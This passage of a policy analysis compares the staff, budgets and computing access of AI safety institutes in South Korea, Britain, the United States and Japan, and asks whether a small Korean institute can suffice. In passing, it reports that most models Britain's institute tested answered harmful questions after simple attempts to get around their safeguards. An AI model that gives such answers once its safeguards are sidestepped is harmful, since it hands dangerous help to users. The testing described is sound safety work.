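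| Late 2024 | Staff | Annual budget | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 130 | No annual figure; £100 million initially | Whole institute; start-up money for more than one year | Asia Business Daily, Japan's Cabinet Office |
| United States | About 30 | Up to $10 million | Whole institute; a ceiling | Japan's Cabinet Office, Center for AI Policy |
| Japan | No public figure found | 380 million yen | Supplementary budget only | Japan's Cabinet Office |
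| South Korea | 8, with about 30 planned | No public figure found | ETRI employees on secondment | Asia Business Daily |

South Korea's target of 30 staff was normal for a new institute outside Britain. The American institute had roughly that many people in 2024, and Japan's had roughly that many a year later.

### The 2026 figures

Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who wants to separate the institute from ETRI, released a budget comparison in September 2026. Kim reported the budgets in won without giving the amounts in their original currencies, so the figures are worth checking against other sources.

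Lee's office put the British institute's annual budget at about 121.6 billion won, which matches £66 million at about 1,840 won to the pound. The Korean figure is also an annual budget, so the comparison is sound.

The American figure from Lee's office, 23.2 billion won (about $15.5 million), is doubtful. FedScoop reported that the American centre, now called CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. Members of Congress used the same number in a letter asking for more money, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Even that may be too high, because Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional wording as "up to $10,000,000". Lee's office may have included money from elsewhere, but 김's article does not explain the difference.

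The figure of "over 80 billion won" for Japan is clearly the 8.8 billion yen that the Cabinet Office listed for strengthening the institute. The money came from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026.

| 2026 | Staff | Annual budget | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 200 | 121.6 billion won | Whole institute | 김, AI Security Institute |
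| United States | 34, with 80 planned | 23.2 billion won, or about 15 billion by American accounts | Staff figure may date from 2024 | 김, FedScoop |
| Japan | 31, with 60 planned for 2026 and 200 later | Over 80 billion won | Staff include people with other jobs; budget is supplementary and includes outside research | 김, Japan's Cabinet Office |
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office; no public total found | 8.9 billion won | Unclear whether the budget includes pay | 김 |

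By Lee's figures, Britain's institute had 13.7 times the budget of South Korea's, Japan's had at least 9 times and the American institute had 2.6 times. If the American budget was $10 million, the American ratio falls to about 1.7.

South Korea also has the smallest economy of the four. The next table adjusts for this, using rounded 2025 GDP figures of $1.9 trillion for South Korea, $4 trillion for Britain, $4.3 trillion for Japan and $30.6 trillion for the United States.

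| | Budget compared with South Korea's | GDP compared with South Korea's | Budget relative to GDP, compared with South Korea's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 13.7 times | 2.1 times | About 6 times |
| Japan | At least 9 times | 2.3 times | About 4 times |
| United States | 2.6 times | 16 times | About one-sixth |

Adjusting for the size of each economy halves South Korea's spending gap with Britain and Japan and reverses the one with the United States. By that measure, South Korea spent about six times as much on its institute as the United States did.

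Budgets adjusted for country size are a reasonable measure of how much effort a government is making, but unadjusted budgets are more useful for judging what its institute can do. Testing a model for help with cyberattacks costs about the same in Seoul as in London, and smaller countries don't pay less for computing.

### Is it fair to compare 6 people with 200?

A 2026 Edaily headline, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’*, compared 200 "AI safety evaluation staff" in Britain and 34 in the United States with "a mere 6" in South Korea. The comparison is unfair because the British figure covers the whole institute, including people who work on policy, strategy and operations, while the Korean figure includes only those who personally test models.

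The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, which would make the ratio about 17 to 1 instead of 33 to 1. Japan's Cabinet Office counted slightly fewer specialists, 90, in September 2025. Even 17 to 1 probably exaggerates the gap, because Britain's technical staff include researchers who work on subjects such as alignment, while the Korean figure of six excludes everyone in the Korean institute's research section.

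The last public figure for the South Korean institute's total staff, 14 people, dates from mid-2025. By that figure, the British institute is about 14 times as large. If the South Korean institute has since reached its target of 30, the British one is about 7 times as large. Britain plans to expand its institute to 300 people.

The American headcount in the 2026 comparison may be two years old. Lee's office gave 34 current staff and 80 planned, very close to the "about 30" and 80 in the Japanese document, which Japanese officials marked as 2024 information. Lee's office may, however, have had a newer source.

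In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, which had a staff of 34, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. Reuters also used a new name for the organisation, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

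Japan's total of 31 includes people who also hold jobs at the host agency, IPA, or at the research institute RIKEN. Some of the planned growth will come from secondments, and the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Three would handle administration, five would write guidelines for particular industries and do related work, and only three would work on security, so if the institute grew to 60 people this way, not all of them would be testers.

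Japan's longer-term target is also not firm. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked in December 2025 for a staff of 200, to match Britain, but under the Cabinet Office's roadmap the institute would reach 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 within about three years.

### What does Japan's 8.8 billion yen pay for?

Much of Japan's money seems to go to people outside the institute. The Cabinet Office's list includes tests for Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents, preparations for a test facility and research on robots that work alongside people. The government commissions the robot research from AIST, a large national laboratory, although the money counts as strengthening the safety institute.

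In one project under the programme, money passes from the Cabinet Office to Japan's economy ministry, then to IPA and finally to private contractors, according to the ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The contractors help produce guides, testing tools and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The project's targets include one guide, one tool for testing agents and three datasets.

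The British institute's budget comes to about 600 million won per staff member, and the Japanese institute's to about 2.6 billion. Japan surely doesn't pay its staff four times as much, so most of its money must go elsewhere. If South Korea's institute still has about 14 people, its budget comes to roughly 640 million won per person, close to the British level. On that assumption, the Korean institute is very small, but its budget is not unusually low for its size.

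The Japanese sum is also unlikely to be a normal year's budget. Japan's regular budget for fiscal 2025 included only 600 million yen (about 5.5 billion won) for AI safety work across all ministries, less than South Korea gave its institute in 2026. Japanese officials know this is a problem, and the Cabinet Office's plan includes a study of how to fund the institute reliably.

Each of these budgets leaves out some of what the institute gets from its host, such as administrative support from ETRI. In the United States, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million. CAISI's testers can also ask other NIST staff for help that isn't counted in CAISI's budget.

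After these corrections, the gap with Britain is still very large. The funding gap with the United States is small, and the gap with Japan depends heavily on whether the 2026 funding continues.

### What the money buys

Britain's institute has used its money to hire people who could work at the leading AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

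South Korea could afford to match the top British salaries for a few people. Ten researchers at 200 million won each would cost 2 billion won, less than a quarter of the institute's 2026 budget. ETRI's pay rules may therefore be as much of an obstacle as the size of the budget. Japan has the same difficulty, and in December 2025 a committee of its governing party proposed letting the Japanese institute pay more than the civil service does.

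The difference in computing is even greater. Britain's institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, while South Korea's has five servers. The British institute shares those facilities with other researchers, so the £1.5 billion should not be added to its budget, but its priority access lets it run a very large model when it needs to.

Guaranteed computing time may be the easiest part of the British approach to copy. The Korean government plans to buy GPU servers in 2027, and it could guarantee the safety institute a small share of the time on them without increasing the institute's budget.

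Britain's institute has more staff and computing power, and it has tested more models. By May 2024 it had published results for five large language models, SPRi reported. Most answered harmful questions after simple attempts to get around their safeguards. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before their public launch, according to TIME. The Korean institute does not seem to have published a comparable total.

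Even Britain's institute had limited resources. Irving told TIME that, to be more confident that a model lacks dangerous behaviours, "you need a lot more resources devoted to it". He thought some experiments were possible only inside the companies. At that time, the institute had neither the expertise nor the access to look for dangers in a model's weights.

In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, but he thinks it needs about $100 million, around 17 times the South Korean institute's 2026 budget.

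### Can a small institute be enough?

The case for a small institute is that South Korea doesn't need to repeat everything Britain does. Whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on which country tests it. If British researchers have already tested this well, six Korean researchers repeating the test would add very little.

A good score on foreign tests is not enough to judge how safe a model is for Korean users, as Director Kim Myuhng-joo told 김 in November 2026. Few foreign institutes will write thousands of test questions in Korean, or know which insults, scams and political rumours matter in South Korea. A small team can do this well and can run the tests with free foreign software such as Britain's Inspect.

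Institutes can share computing power as well as software. SPRi reported that Britain agreed in 2024 to let Canada's institute use British computing for joint research. By the day its own institute opened, South Korea had promised to sign agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan on exchanging technology and staff. An arrangement like Canada's would help the Korean institute more than a few extra servers would.

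Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada, whose institutes rely on open-source tools and the wider research community to produce practical guidance. Britain and the United States instead build their governments' own ability to test models.

The American example suggests a few dozen people can do serious testing. In July 2026 CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its usefulness in cyberattacks, its biological risks and ways around its safeguards. But CAISI has advantages that South Korea lacks. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements for early access to models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

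Japan's experience shows the risk of having a small institute. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office concluded that the Japanese institute had too few people and too little money to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations. The institute used the results of national laboratories, had recently begun paying companies such as NEC to develop tools, and in practice mostly produced guides for businesses. South Korea's institute has six testers who at least run models themselves, and it should protect that ability even if it has to write fewer guidelines.

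Relying on other countries also works only while they share what they find. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Britain often keeps its results private. An institute that leaves the most dangerous risks to its partners may be unable to see their results when it needs them.

The South Korean institute also has work that nobody else will do. British testers have little reason to spend weeks on a model from Naver or LG that few people outside South Korea use. As Korean models improve, somebody will have to check them for the same dangerous abilities that the British institute looks for in American ones, and that requires specialists in biology and cybersecurity as well as in the Korean language.

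The Korean institute can therefore be much smaller than Britain's, but it still needs some expertise in every major risk. About 30 people, with guaranteed computing time and good access to British results, could probably cover Korean models and Korean-language safeguards. Six testers are too few even for that, because each new model needs testing and existing models need retesting as they are updated.
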